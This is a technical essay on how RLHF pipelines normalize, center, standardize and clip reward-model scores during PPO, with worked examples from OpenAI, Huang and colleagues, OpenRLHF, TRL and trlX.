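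The code runs this procedure both before and after training each reward model. The final layer starts with random weights, so the first pass gives the training loss a standard starting scale. Training then changes the mean and spread, so the second pass measures them again.

During PPO, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward model many times, but they always computed the normalization statistics from the pretrained model's responses. A score of 1.75 therefore meant the same thing under the first reward model and the last. Had they used the current policy's responses, each replacement would have reset the average score to zero and hidden the policy's progress. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) cites Ziegler and colleagues for normalizing rewards to zero mean and unit variance, but its formula uses a batch of the current policy's responses,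 so the zero point moves with the policy.

The choice of texts also suits the 2019 code's zero-initialized value head. The policy starts as a copy of the pretrained model, so its first samples score about 0 on average, and the value model has almost no offset to learn.

The fixed scale made β easier to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. At the start of training, an increase of one standard deviation in the score therefore offset the penalty for 10 nats of KL divergence on news articles and 33 nats on Reddit posts.

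### From gain and bias to a bias alone

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifts the trained reward model's outputs so that the dataset's reference summaries, which Reddit users wrote for their own posts, average 0. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* adds a bias before reinforcement learning begins so that the labelers' demonstrations have a mean score of 0. The only stated reason for the bias is that the reward model's loss doesn't change when the reward shifts. In the notation above, both procedures fix $g$ at 1 and set $b = -\mu_{\text{ref}}$, where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average raw score of the human texts.

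Without the gain, the same β again sets a different trade-off under each reward model. This matters less when the reward model stays the same throughout a PPO run. By 2020 OpenAI had switched to collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining its models between batches, so the reward scale no longer jumped during training.

Score differences remain log odds if only a bias is applied, but not if a gain is applied too. After Ziegler and colleagues' normalization, a difference of 1 corresponds to a raw difference of $\sigma_D$. For that difference, the reward model predicts that labelers prefer the higher-scoring response 83% of the time if $\sigma_D$ is 1.6, but only 62% if it is 0.5. The gain therefore makes the scores of an unsure reward model affect the policy as strongly as those of a confident one. Without the gain, the KL penalty keeps a policy trained on an unsure reward model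 closer to the reference model. Which is preferable depends on whether the reward model's confidence is reliable. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models were more accurate when the score difference was larger, but were still poorly calibrated on the varied validation set.

The second change is to the zero point. In 2019, a reward of zero matched the average score of the policy's responses at the start of training. From 2020 on, it matched the average score of human-written texts, so the policy could start well above or below zero.

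### Writing the bias into the reward model

In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues scored each post in the supervised fine-tuning dataset together with its reference summary, averaged the scores and set the result as a bias in the reward model's final layer. The training split of that dataset has 116,722 posts. With a standard deviation of 1.9, the average over all of them has a standard error of less than 0.01. A sample of 1,000 posts would give a standard error of 0.06, which is precise enough to make a full pass unnecessary.

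Several details can spoil the result:

- The reference texts need an EOS token at the end, because the score is the output at that position. In the summary whose outputs appeared earlier, the value is 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token, but −1.83 one word before the question mark.
- The sign has to be right. If the code adds the bias, the bias must be minus the average. Adding the average itself would double the offset, from 4.78 to 9.56 for a typical 6.9-billion-parameter reward model.
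- Padding can differ between the two stages, since generation needs padding on the left and reward model training puts it on the right. Huang and colleagues measured the effect at 6.9 billion parameters, and it shifted the average score by only 0.0005.
- A value model copied from the reward model has to include the constant. If the programmer makes the copy before setting the bias, or subtracts the constant outside the network because the final layer has no bias term, the value model starts too high by the whole average.

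The last mistake recreates the unlearned offset that centering is meant to remove.

### How far the zero point wanders

Huang and colleagues' figures for the highest and lowest scores show that nearly all of the variation between seeds described earlier is a constant shift:

| 2.8-billion-parameter reward models | Average over four seeds | Deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 5.96 | 2.45 |
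| Mean score | 0.93 | 2.39 |
| Lowest score | −5.04 | 2.55 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.36 | 0.21 |

The highest, mean and lowest scores vary across seeds by almost the same amount, while the spread hardly varies. Adding a different constant to each seed's scores would produce this pattern, and a bias can remove such an offset completely.

Huang and colleagues don't state whether they calculated these figures before or after centering, but it was probably before. After centering, the average could differ by 2.39 points between seeds only if reward models trained with different seeds scored the validation summaries very differently relative to the references. The example summaries in the same paper also suggest that the figures were calculated before centering. The lowest validation scores of the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models average −3.02 across seeds, yet the reward model of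 that size that scored the examples gave −3.42 and −3.99 to two ordinary summaries from a supervised model. These two summaries would be among the very worst in the validation data if both sets of scores had the same zero point, but they are unremarkable if centering lowered the example scores by four or five points.

### Reading a centered score

A centered score is easier to interpret, because a positive number means that a response scores higher than the average reference text. But the zero holds only on average over prompts. These are the scores for two of the example posts, with all summaries apart from the references written by models with 1 billion parameters:

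| Summary | Post about getting over a friend | Post about a loud TV |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | −1.66 | 1.34 |
| Supervised model | −3.42 | −3.99 |
| Model after PPO | 2.87 | 1.33 |
| Pretrained model, cut off in mid-sentence | −6.72 | −7.42 |

The scores of the two human references are 3 points apart. Part of that gap may be a difference in quality, and part may be the free constant that every prompt has. The PPO summary of the second post scores 1.33, which only equals its human reference, but the same score would be 3 points above the reference for the first post. The PPO summary of the first post scores 4.53 points above its reference, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99%.

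Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work as normalizing rewards to average zero for every prompt. OpenAI's procedures are weaker because each uses one constant for the whole dataset.

### Fixed scores for unfinished responses

The zero point matters most when an implementation assigns a score by hand. In Ziegler and colleagues' tasks with short story continuations, labelers saw only continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24, cut off at that period. Summaries needed a newline between tokens 55 and 75. The reward model was therefore not trained on responses that broke these rules, and the code gave them a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's output.

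With this normalization, the −1 given to invalid responses was one standard deviation below the pretrained model's average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the pretrained model's valid responses score lower than that. The penalty also grows as the policy improves. Once the policy's average has risen to 2, an invalid response scores 3 points below it.

Later pipelines apply the same idea to responses without an EOS token. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept the −1 for its 2020 summarization models, because the released model's summaries always end with an EOS token and stay under 48 tokens. They also use −1 in their own reproduction, which gives every response a defined score and discourages summaries that run past the length limit.

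Without centering, however, the severity of this penalty depends on where the reward model's mean score happens to fall. The next table shows where −1 falls among the validation scores of reward models with typical standard deviations. It includes 2.8-billion-parameter models whose means are one standard deviation below and above the average across seeds.

| Reward model | Mean score | Position of −1 |
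|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion, low seed | −1.46 | 0.3 standard deviations above the mean |
| 2.8 billion, average seed | 0.93 | 1.4 below |
| 2.8 billion, high seed | 3.31 | 3.2 below |
| 6.9 billion, average seed | 4.78 | 3.0 below |

Under the low seed, if the policy's scores were distributed like these, about 63% of its finished responses would score below the fixed −1, and the policy could raise its reward by never stopping. Under the high seed, hardly any finished response would score that low, and even a rare failure to stop would produce a very large negative advantage. If a bias moved each mean to zero, −1 would be 0.7 standard deviations below the mean for all the 2.8-billion-parameter models and 0.5 below it at 6.9 billion. The remaining difference comes from the scale of the scores, and the 2019 gain would have removed that difference too.

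Centering on human texts has a weakness here that the 2019 method did not have. The fixed score of −1 for running past the length limit is low relative to the references, but it discourages the policy from doing so only if the policy's own summaries usually score above −1. The supervised model's two example summaries score −3.42 and −3.99, so a policy that began with such summaries would gain 2.4 and 3.0 points on these posts by running past the limit. After PPO, the summaries score 2.87 and 1.33, and the policy would lose 3.9 and 2.3 points. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, but the starting policy's average score is easy to check before choosing the fixed score.

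### Subtracting a penalty instead

TRL's current PPO trainer handles unfinished responses differently. According to Hugging Face's documentation, its `missing_eos_penalty` option subtracts a positive constant from the score of any response that doesn't end with an EOS token. The option is off by default, but Hugging Face recommends setting it. The calculations below use 1.0, the value in Hugging Face's examples.

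If every score rises by $c$, the score of an unfinished response becomes $s + c - 1$, so the deduction is still 1 point whatever the reward model's zero point. Its size relative to the spread of scores does depend on the reward model's scale. In the reproduction, 1 point is 0.7 standard deviations for a typical 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.5 for a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The reward model gave the pretrained model's cut-off texts scores of −6.72 and −7.42. A fixed score of −1 would raise both above the supervised model's finished summaries. Subtracting 1.0 instead would lower them to −7.72 and −8.42, well below those summaries.

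But subtraction relies on an output that the reward model's training never shaped. For the summary that ends in "leave me alone?", the reward model outputs −3.93 at "me" and 0.24 at the question mark. If the length limit had cut the summary off at those points, it would score −4.93 and −0.76 with the deduction, but −1 in both cases with a fixed score. Outputs before the EOS token are almost always negative, so subtraction usually gives a score below −1. But this may not hold for the texts that a policy finds during PPO. If some kind of unfinished text had an output of 6, it would still score 5 after the deduction, and the policy could learn to produce it. A fixed score prevents this because no unfinished response can score above −1.

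### Centering while training the reward model

The offset can also be removed while the reward model is still learning. TRL's reward trainer has an option for this, `center_rewards_coefficient`, based on *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). It adds a second term to the loss for each pair of responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \eta\,(r_w + r_l)^2,$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and $\eta$ is a small coefficient. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum. Scores of 3 and 1 have a sum of 4, so the second term is 16η. Moving them to 1 and −1 reduces it to zero and leaves the first term as it was. The two terms therefore don't compete over the scores of a pair, although they share the network's weights.

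Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, used a similar-looking term in the reward model for ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. They had noticed that the distribution of scores was volatile during training, and added $r_w^2 + r_l^2$ to the loss. This term also affects the scale, as rewriting it shows:

$$r_w^2 + r_l^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_w + r_l)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_w - r_l)^2.$$

The first half centers the pair and the second half shrinks the difference. Scores of 1 and −1 still incur a penalty of 2, so the loss keeps pulling them together. With an illustrative coefficient of 0.01, the difference for a pair that labelers always rank the same way would stop growing at about 3.4 points, whereas the ordinary loss would keep increasing it. The penalty also slightly distorts the log odds. For a pair that labelers rank the same way 73% of the time, the best difference falls from 1 to 0.95.

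Both terms set a different zero point from OpenAI's. They pull the midpoint of each compared pair's scores toward zero, prompt by prompt, so they can also reduce reward offsets that differ between prompts. Zero then represents the typical quality of the responses in the comparison data, and human reference texts may score above or below it. The centering is only approximate because the network has to learn it and generalize it to new prompts. A developer who wants the reference texts to average exactly zero can still measure their average score afterward and subtract it.

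### What experiments show about the bias

OpenAI's papers and Huang and colleagues' reproduction describe applying the reference-text bias, but none of them compares PPO runs that differ only in this constant. Huang and colleagues did test whitening per-token rewards, which is a separate operation.

Such a test would probably show little effect in their own setup, because their value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so a constant in both cancels out of the advantages. The constant does not shift the −1 reward for a missing EOS token, so the bias in that pipeline mainly determines how severe this penalty is relative to the other rewards. The effect might be larger with a zero-initialized value head.

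The closest experiment comes from Hou and colleagues, who subtracted a different amount for every prompt. Before PPO, they generated one reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to each prompt. During PPO, the score of a new response $y$ was

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the KL penalty subtracted as usual. Their reward model gave very different scores to different kinds of tasks, such as creative writing and mathematics, and a single constant can't correct for that. The references came from almost the same distribution as the policy's first responses, so the rewards started near zero.

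This method removes the variation between prompts but adds noise from the score of a single reference response. If the variance of the scores is $B$ between prompts and $W$ among responses to the same prompt, the total variance changes from $B + W$ to $2W$, which is a reduction only when $B$ is larger than $W$. The value model can also learn to predict from a prompt that it belongs to a high-scoring task much more easily than that its reference response happened to be poor.

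Hou and colleagues trained ChatGLM-32B with and without the reference scores, keeping the other settings the same. The reward improved similarly in both cases. They credit the near-zero starting reward with stabilizing training and report a benefit in the training loss too. However, they write that the KL divergence rose much less *without* the reference scores, so that the policy stayed closer to the original model, "as expected". Taken literally, this counts against their method, so they may have swapped the two labels.

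They don't report whether the two final models differed in quality. They also used no reward or advantage normalization in their PPO experiments, because the reference scores had already made training stable. If the run without reference scores also lacked normalization, the comparison shows the effect of adding per-prompt centering to a pipeline with no other normalization. An implementation that already whitens its advantages might gain less from centering.

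## Standardizing scores with stored or running statistics

Standardization corrects both the offset and the scale of the scores, while a bias corrects only the offset. Ziegler and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation from the pretrained model's responses. Later open-source libraries compute them from other texts. OpenRLHF saves a mean and standard deviation with the reward model, while TRL's former PPO trainer computed them from the scores of the policy's own responses and updated them with every batch. With stored statistics, a text keeps the same score throughout a run, but the statistics may be a poor match for the policy's responses. Running statistics change with those responses, so the same text can score 2.7 early in training and 0.4 later.

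### Statistics saved with the reward model

OpenRLHF is a library that spreads the several models needed for RLHF across many GPUs. Its reward models come with a configuration file that mostly lists architectural details, such as the number of layers, but also has entries named `mean` and `std`. Six published reward models have these values:

| Reward model built on | Stored mean | Stored standard deviation |
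|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 1.37 | 7.08 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.32 | 10.32 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.73 | 9.23 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.04 | 1.97 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | −0.75 | 3.51 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.18 | 2.57 |

With normalization on, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the raw output and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the two stored numbers. Suppose two of these reward models both give "Only until noon" a raw output of 3.4. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model's statistics turn it into (3.4 − 0.32)/10.32 = 0.30, an ordinary score. Those of the Llama 3.1 model turn it into (3.4 + 0.18)/2.57 = 1.39, which would put the answer in roughly the top tenth if the scores follow a normal distribution.

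The Pythia models' standard deviations are surprisingly large. If score differences are log odds, a gap of 10.32 points between two answers to the same prompt means that the reward model puts the odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred at about 30,000 to 1. A model with 160 million parameters should not be that confident. Training for too long may have inflated the scale of its scores. Much of the spread may also lie between prompts, since the training comparisons are between answers to the same prompt and don't constrain a constant added to all of that prompt's scores.

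All six files also set `normalize_reward` to false, so the statistics have no effect until the user turns normalization on. The paper *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented the OpenRLHF library and listed reward normalization among its tricks for stable PPO training. The option was then called `--normalize_reward`. It is now `--reward.normalize_enable`, and the PPO command in the library's package description includes it.

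The configuration files suggest that OpenRLHF's normalization statistics stay fixed during PPO, although its *RL Training Guide* calls the option "Online running mean/std normalization". Merging new scores into a running mean requires the number of scores the old mean covers, and the files contain no such count. OpenRLHF also lets users host the reward model on a separate server and set the option there. Running statistics on such a server would mix the scores of all training runs that share it, which would be an odd design.

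Fixed statistics that come with the reward model must have been computed from texts that existed before PPO began, most likely the comparison data. A user can check whether the statistics are fixed by scoring the same text at the start and end of a run. Fixed statistics give the same score both times. The calculations below assume fixed statistics.

### What the option changes under OpenRLHF's defaults

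OpenRLHF sets λ to 1 by default, and Hu and colleagues normalize advantages with statistics pooled across all GPUs. With both choices in place, subtracting $\mu$ has almost no effect on the policy. When λ = 1, an unlearned offset shifts every token's advantage equally, so subtracting the average advantage removes it.

Dividing the score by σ before subtracting the KL penalty changes the effective β to βσ. Whitening the advantages can't undo this, because it cancels only a scale that the score and the penalty share. At OpenRLHF's default β of 0.01, turning normalization on has roughly the same effect on the policy as raising β to 0.026 for the Llama 3.1 reward model and to 0.10 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Comparing runs with and without normalization at the same β therefore also compares two strengths of the KL penalty.

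The option matters more to the value model, which predicts values in the same units as the score. OpenRLHF's default value clip range of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for standardized scores, but only 5% of a standard deviation for the raw scores of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

OpenRLHF also clips scores to a range from −10 to 10 by default. For standardized scores, this is ten standard deviations in each direction, so the limit would only affect broken outputs. If the user forgets the option to standardize, the limit applies to raw scores, which can exceed it far more often. If scores are normally distributed with each model's stored mean and standard deviation, the limit would clip a third of the scores from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 0.5% from the Llama 3 model and 0.01% from the Llama 3.1 model.

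OpenRLHF's `--reward.stop_properly_penalty_coef` setting works badly with scores centered on zero. It multiplies the reward for a response that hits the length limit by a number between 0 and 1. With a coefficient of 0.5, a score of 2 drops to 1, as intended, but a score of −2 rises to −1, so the policy gains by letting a poor response run past the limit. This can't happen when rewards are never negative, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong answers. Standardizing, however, makes about half of the scores used to compute the statistics negative.

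A negative coefficient instead replaces the reward, and OpenRLHF's example is −0.5. This is safer, although about 31% of standardized scores from a normal distribution are below −0.5.

### When the value model is a copy of the reward model

Hu and colleagues initialize the value model from the reward model's weights. If an implementation then standardizes the reward model's outputs, it must standardize the value model's outputs in the same way. Otherwise, the value model's first predictions are in raw units while the rewards are in standardized units.

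The size of the mistake depends on the reward model. For a response that scores two standard deviations above the stored mean, the Llama 3.1 model's raw output is 4.96, so an unadjusted copy would predict 4.96 at the last token, where the reward is 2.0. A copy of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would predict 20.9, where the reward is also 2.0. With a value clip range of 0.5, the value model would need about 6 batches to correct the error for Llama and about 38 for Pythia. OpenRLHF's example command processes 100,000 prompts in batches of 1,024, or about 98 batches.

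OpenRLHF's `--critic.freezing_steps` setting keeps the policy fixed for the first updates while the value model adjusts. This would limit the damage from such a mismatch, but the policy would not learn from those batches.

### Why stored statistics may not fit the policy

Standardizing with a stored mean and standard deviation gives scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 only on the texts used to compute those statistics. Comparison data usually contain good and bad responses from several models or people, whereas a batch of PPO samples comes from one policy. The prompts can differ too. The example commands in OpenRLHF's package description train the reward model on one dataset and draw the PPO prompts from another. Hu and colleagues sampled their PPO prompts from the datasets used for their comparisons, which removes the mismatch in prompts but not in responses.

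Suppose a policy's responses have raw scores with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 under the Llama 3.1 reward model. Standardizing them with the stored statistics gives a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The value model then has to learn the remaining offset of 1.0, and the KL penalty is larger relative to the spread of the scores than the user may expect from "standardized" rewards.

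Score variation between prompts causes a similar problem even if the policy writes exactly like the comparison data. If two thirds of the stored variance lies between prompts, the scores of different responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ after standardization. PPO learns from these within-prompt differences, because a good value model predicts the part of the score that depends on the prompt alone.

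Still, these mismatches stay constant. A text that scores 1.39 in the first batch also scores 1.39 in the last, so the effective β doesn't change. A developer who dislikes the resulting scale can measure the policy's scores once and adjust β.

### Merging a batch into running statistics

Running statistics need no separate dataset. The program keeps a mean, a variance and a count of all scores so far, and merges each new batch into them. Let the old scores have count $n_A$, mean $\mu_A$ and variance $v_A$, and the new batch $n_B$, $\mu_B$ and $v_B$. With $n = n_A + n_B$ and $d = \mu_B - \mu_A$, the merged statistics are

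$$\mu = \mu_A + d\,\frac{n_B}{n}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\left(n_A v_A + n_B v_B + d^2\,\frac{n_A n_B}{n}\right).$$

The first two terms in the parentheses add up the spread within each group. The last term adds the spread from the distance between the two means, so leaving it out would make the variance too small whenever the policy's average score moves. The result equals the mean and variance of all the scores pooled, but the program doesn't have to store the old scores. The documentation of OmniSafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, cites a report by Tony Chan, Gene Golub and Randall LeVeque for such formulas.

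Take a first batch with scores −1, 0, 1 and 4. Its mean is 1 and its variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.5. The second batch has scores 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5. The distance $d$ is 2, so the merged mean is 1 + 2 × 4/8 = 2. The merged variance is

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(4 \times 3.5 + 4 \times 0.5 + 2^2 \times \frac{4 \times 4}{8}\right) = \frac{14 + 2 + 8}{8} = 3.$$

A third of this variance comes from the rise in the average. (Some implementations divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which makes no practical difference after a few hundred scores.)

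### TRL's former score options

TRL's PPO trainer used to offer running statistics through three settings, all off by default in version 0.11.4 of Hugging Face's documentation. The user computed the scores and passed them to the trainer, which then did the following, according to Hugging Face's code:

1. If `use_score_scaling` was on, the trainer merged the batch into the running statistics.
2. It divided the scores by the updated running standard deviation. If `use_score_norm` was also on, it subtracted the running mean first.
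3. If `score_clip` was set to a number δ, it limited the scores to the range from −δ to δ.

`use_score_norm` did nothing by itself, because the code checked it only when scaling was on. `score_clip` worked even without scaling, but δ was then in raw units. If a classifier's score was a probability, a `score_clip` of 0.5 without scaling would have given the same reward to every text scoring above 0.5.

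With the two example batches, a raw score of 4 becomes:

| | In batch 1 | In batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean | 1 | 2 |
| Running standard deviation | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Division only | 2.14 | 2.31 |
| Subtraction and division | 1.60 | 1.15 |

The same score rises when it is only divided by the smaller standard deviation, but falls when the higher mean is also subtracted.

The trainer updated the statistics before using them, so the first batch was always, in effect, whitened with its own mean and standard deviation. In later batches, the history carried more weight. The second batch's scores average 0.58 after normalization, whereas whitening would have set their average to 0. Running statistics therefore preserve part of the policy's progress in the rewards. They also amplify tiny differences less when all responses in a batch score nearly the same, because the running standard deviation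 still includes the wider spread of earlier batches. Whitening would stretch those differences to a standard deviation of 1.

The estimates settle quickly at the trainer's default batch size of 128. For normally distributed scores, the standard deviation is typically off by about 6% after one batch and about 2% after ten batches from an unchanged policy. The main danger at the start is a batch of identical scores. If every response in the first batch earned a reward of 1, the running standard deviation would be 0, and the code would divide by a safety constant of about 10⁻⁷. Each reward would become more than 8 million if the code only divided, or 0 if it subtracted the mean first.

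Penalties that the user applied before passing the scores to the trainer also affected the statistics. Suppose finished responses have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the user gives a score of −10 to the 5% of responses that don't finish. The standard deviation of the whole batch is then 2.4, so dividing by it shrinks the differences between finished responses to 42% of their original size. Clipping didn't prevent this because the trainer clipped the scores after updating the statistics.

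The trainer that replaced this one in TRL has no running score statistics and no score clipping. Users who want standardized scores have to build the mean and standard deviation into the reward model, as OpenAI did in 2019 with a gain and a bias.

### How running statistics drift

A running mean averages scores over all of training, so it lags behind the current scores of an improving policy. The running standard deviation also grows, because the history contains both low early scores and high later ones.

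If the policy's average score rises steadily, both effects have simple formulas. Let the average start at $a$ and have risen by $m$ so far, and let the scores within each batch have a standard deviation of $s$. Then the running mean is $a + m/2$, halfway up, and the running variance is

$$s^2 + \frac{m^2}{12}.$$

The second term is the variance of a quantity spread evenly over an interval of width $m$.

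For a worked example, let the policy's average raw score rise from −3 to 3 over 200 batches, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each batch. The rise is invented, but two of Huang and colleagues' printed examples show gaps of similar size: on the two posts, the summaries after PPO scored 6.3 and 5.3 points higher than the supervised model's. The trainer subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation, and β is set to 0.05. The next table follows one fixed text with a raw score of 1:

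| Share of training done | Policy's average raw score | Running mean | Running standard deviation | Standardized score of the text | Effective β in raw units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | −3.0 | −3.0 | 1.50 | 2.67 | 0.075 |
| 25% | −1.5 | −2.25 | 1.56 | 2.08 | 0.078 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.73 | 1.44 | 0.087 |
| 75% | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.98 | 0.88 | 0.099 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.29 | 0.44 | 0.115 |

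The text's standardized score falls from 2.67 to 0.44 although neither the text nor the reward model has changed. Most of that fall comes from the changing mean, which is the less harmful part. Shifting all scores by the same amount doesn't affect the ideal policy, and here the shift is about 0.01 per batch, slow enough for the value model to follow.

The change in scale does affect what the policy should do. By the end, it takes 53% more raw score to offset each nat of KL divergence than it did at the beginning, so the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model more strongly as the policy improves. This may be desirable, but the user did not choose it, and the size of the effect depends on how fast the scores rise.

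Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean causes the same drift in β, because only the standard deviation affects the drift. The text's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.44.

The running statistics keep changing after the policy stops changing. If the policy's average stays at 3 for another 200 batches, the running mean rises to 1.5 and the running standard deviation to 2.45. The policy's standardized average then drops from 1.31 to 0.61, so a plot of the standardized reward would show a decline even though the raw scores have not fallen. Developers therefore need to log raw scores. Hugging Face's example code for the former trainer passes the original scores to the logging function, so its plots avoid this problem.

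TRL's former trainer could also partly correct the drift in β because, by default, it adjusted the KL coefficient, using the same target and horizon as OpenAI's 2019 code. A fixed coefficient would not correct the drift at all. To cancel the drift in the example, the coefficient would have to fall to 65% of its initial value. Over 200 batches of 128 responses, or 25,600 episodes, a controller with OpenAI's 20% limit could lower it no further than 60%, so it could cancel the drift only if it worked at that limit nearly all the time.

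### Restarting and freezing the statistics

Resuming an interrupted run can change the rewards more abruptly than drift does. The former TRL trainer started new running statistics each time it was constructed. If someone saved only the model's weights at the end of the example and then resumed training, the statistics would come from the next batch alone, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The text's score would jump from 0.44 to −1.33, and the effective β would fall back from 0.115 to 0.075. The saved value model would still predict an average score of about 1.3, while the new average would be 0. To avoid this, a checkpoint has to include the running mean, variance and count.

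The same issue exists outside language models. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.vector.stateful_reward*, part of a widely used collection of reinforcement learning environments, warns that the wrapper will scale rewards incorrectly if it is new or the policy changed recently. The wrapper has a setting that freezes the statistics, so it keeps using them without updating them.

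Freezing the statistics could also work for PPO on language models. In the example, a trainer that froze them after the first batch would score the text at 2.67 throughout and keep the effective β at 0.075. With 128 responses, the standard deviation would typically be off by 6%, and the effective β would stay off by the same amount, which is small next to a drift of 53%. The frozen statistics would also describe the policy's own responses to the PPO prompts, unlike statistics from comparison data. But they couldn't adapt if the spread of the policy's scores later narrowed or widened.

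trlX, an RLHF library from the research group CarperAI, makes this choice explicit. Its `scale_reward` setting lets users choose between running statistics, which drift as the policy changes, and reference statistics, which stay fixed.

A tutorial for the same library avoids dividing altogether. In Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, which uses trlX to reproduce OpenAI's summarization experiment, the reward function subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same post:

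$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{human}}).$$

This is Hou and colleagues' method with a human text as the reference. It never drifts, but it leaves the scale as it was. The tutorial's reason for the step is that raw scores have high variance, yet the noise in a single reference score can also increase the variance. The two posts from Huang and colleagues' paper, whose human summaries scored −1.66 and 1.34, show how this can go wrong:

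| | Post about getting over a friend | Post about a loud TV | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, original score | −3.42 | −3.99 | 0.57 |
| Supervised model, minus human score | −1.76 | −5.33 | 3.57 |
| Model after PPO, original score | 2.87 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Model after PPO, minus human score | 4.53 | −0.01 | 4.54 |

Subtraction widens the gap between the posts by 3 points for both models. Two posts are too few to show the effect on a whole dataset, but it would be easy to measure the variance with and without subtraction before training.

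### Clipping standardized scores

Clipping after standardization turns the raw output $r$ into

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Clipping protects training from extreme scores, which could otherwise let one response dominate its batch. If the policy produces a strange text that the reward model scores 8 standard deviations above the mean, a clipping threshold δ of 2 reduces its reward to 2.

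Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a guide to an older version of TRL, shows an example with both score options on and `score_clip=0.5`, and attributes the idea to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). A limit of 0.5 does much more than remove outliers. For normally distributed scores, different limits have these effects:

| δ | Scores moved to one of the limits | Standard deviation after clipping | Pairs of responses that end up with equal rewards |
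|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.43 | 19% |
| 1 | 32% | 0.72 | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

When standardized scores are clipped at ±0.5, the best 31% of responses all receive 0.5 and the worst 31% all receive −0.5. The reward is then close to a three-way label of good, bad or in between. PPO can still learn to avoid poor responses, but an excellent response gets no more reward than one that is slightly better than average.

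Clipping also limits how far the ideal policy can move. Clipped rewards differ by at most 2δ, so the odds of one response over another can grow by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 0.5 and the former TRL trainer's initial β of 0.2, this factor is e⁵, or about 148. Without clipping, the odds of a response 3 standard deviations above the mean over one 3 below it would grow by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. Changing β can compensate for dividing by σ but not for clipping, because clipping gives the same reward to all scores beyond the same limit.

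The appropriate clipping limit also depends on whether the mean is subtracted. For Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward models, dividing by the standard deviation of 1.91 without subtracting the mean of 4.78 gives scores centered on 2.5. With a δ of 0.5, about 98% of them would be clipped to the maximum reward, leaving PPO almost nothing to learn from. `score_clip=0.5` makes sense only with `use_score_norm` on, as in Hugging Face's example.

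Even with subtraction, a lagging running mean can produce the same problem more slowly. In the drift example, 31% of responses in the first batch exceed the upper limit of 0.5, rising to 49% after a quarter of training and 66% halfway through. By the end, the policy's standardized scores average 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.65, and 89% of its responses receive the maximum. In a real run, the scores would probably stop rising earlier because the reward would no longer distinguish most responses. A δ of 2 would clip 15% of the responses in the last batch. A δ of 5 would clip almost none of them but would still clip the text at 8 standard deviations.

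## Experiments on standardized and clipped scores

Published PPO experiments show that limiting very high scores can delay or prevent collapse. There is much less evidence that standardization alone helps. In the most direct comparison, the run with standardized scores collapsed just like the run with raw scores. The results are hard to interpret because none of the researchers report retuning β after changing the scale of the scores.

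### The 2023 experiments behind the library options

Zheng, Dou and colleagues ran the experiments behind the score options in TRL's former trainer and reported them in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on a million instruction examples. Their PPO prompts were 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 prompts that test whether a model stays harmless, and the comparison runs used a random subset. They stopped each run once they had seen enough of its curves, and don't report repeating any run with another seed.

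Plain PPO failed even though the reward rose and the losses converged smoothly. People and GPT-4 did not find the responses any better than the supervised model's. The policy had settled on a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Because reward also rises in failing runs, it can't be used as a sign of stability. To distinguish good runs from bad ones, Zheng and colleagues instead chose the KL divergence from the supervised model, the average response length and the perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens. In a collapse, the policy moves far from the supervised model, its responses grow longer and their perplexity falls.

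They compared three treatments with plain PPO:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Same pattern as plain PPO |
| Standardizing scores, then clipping them to ±δ | More stable, with less change in the policy when δ is small |
| Whitening advantages in each minibatch, then clipping them | Similar to clipped scores if the limit is tight |

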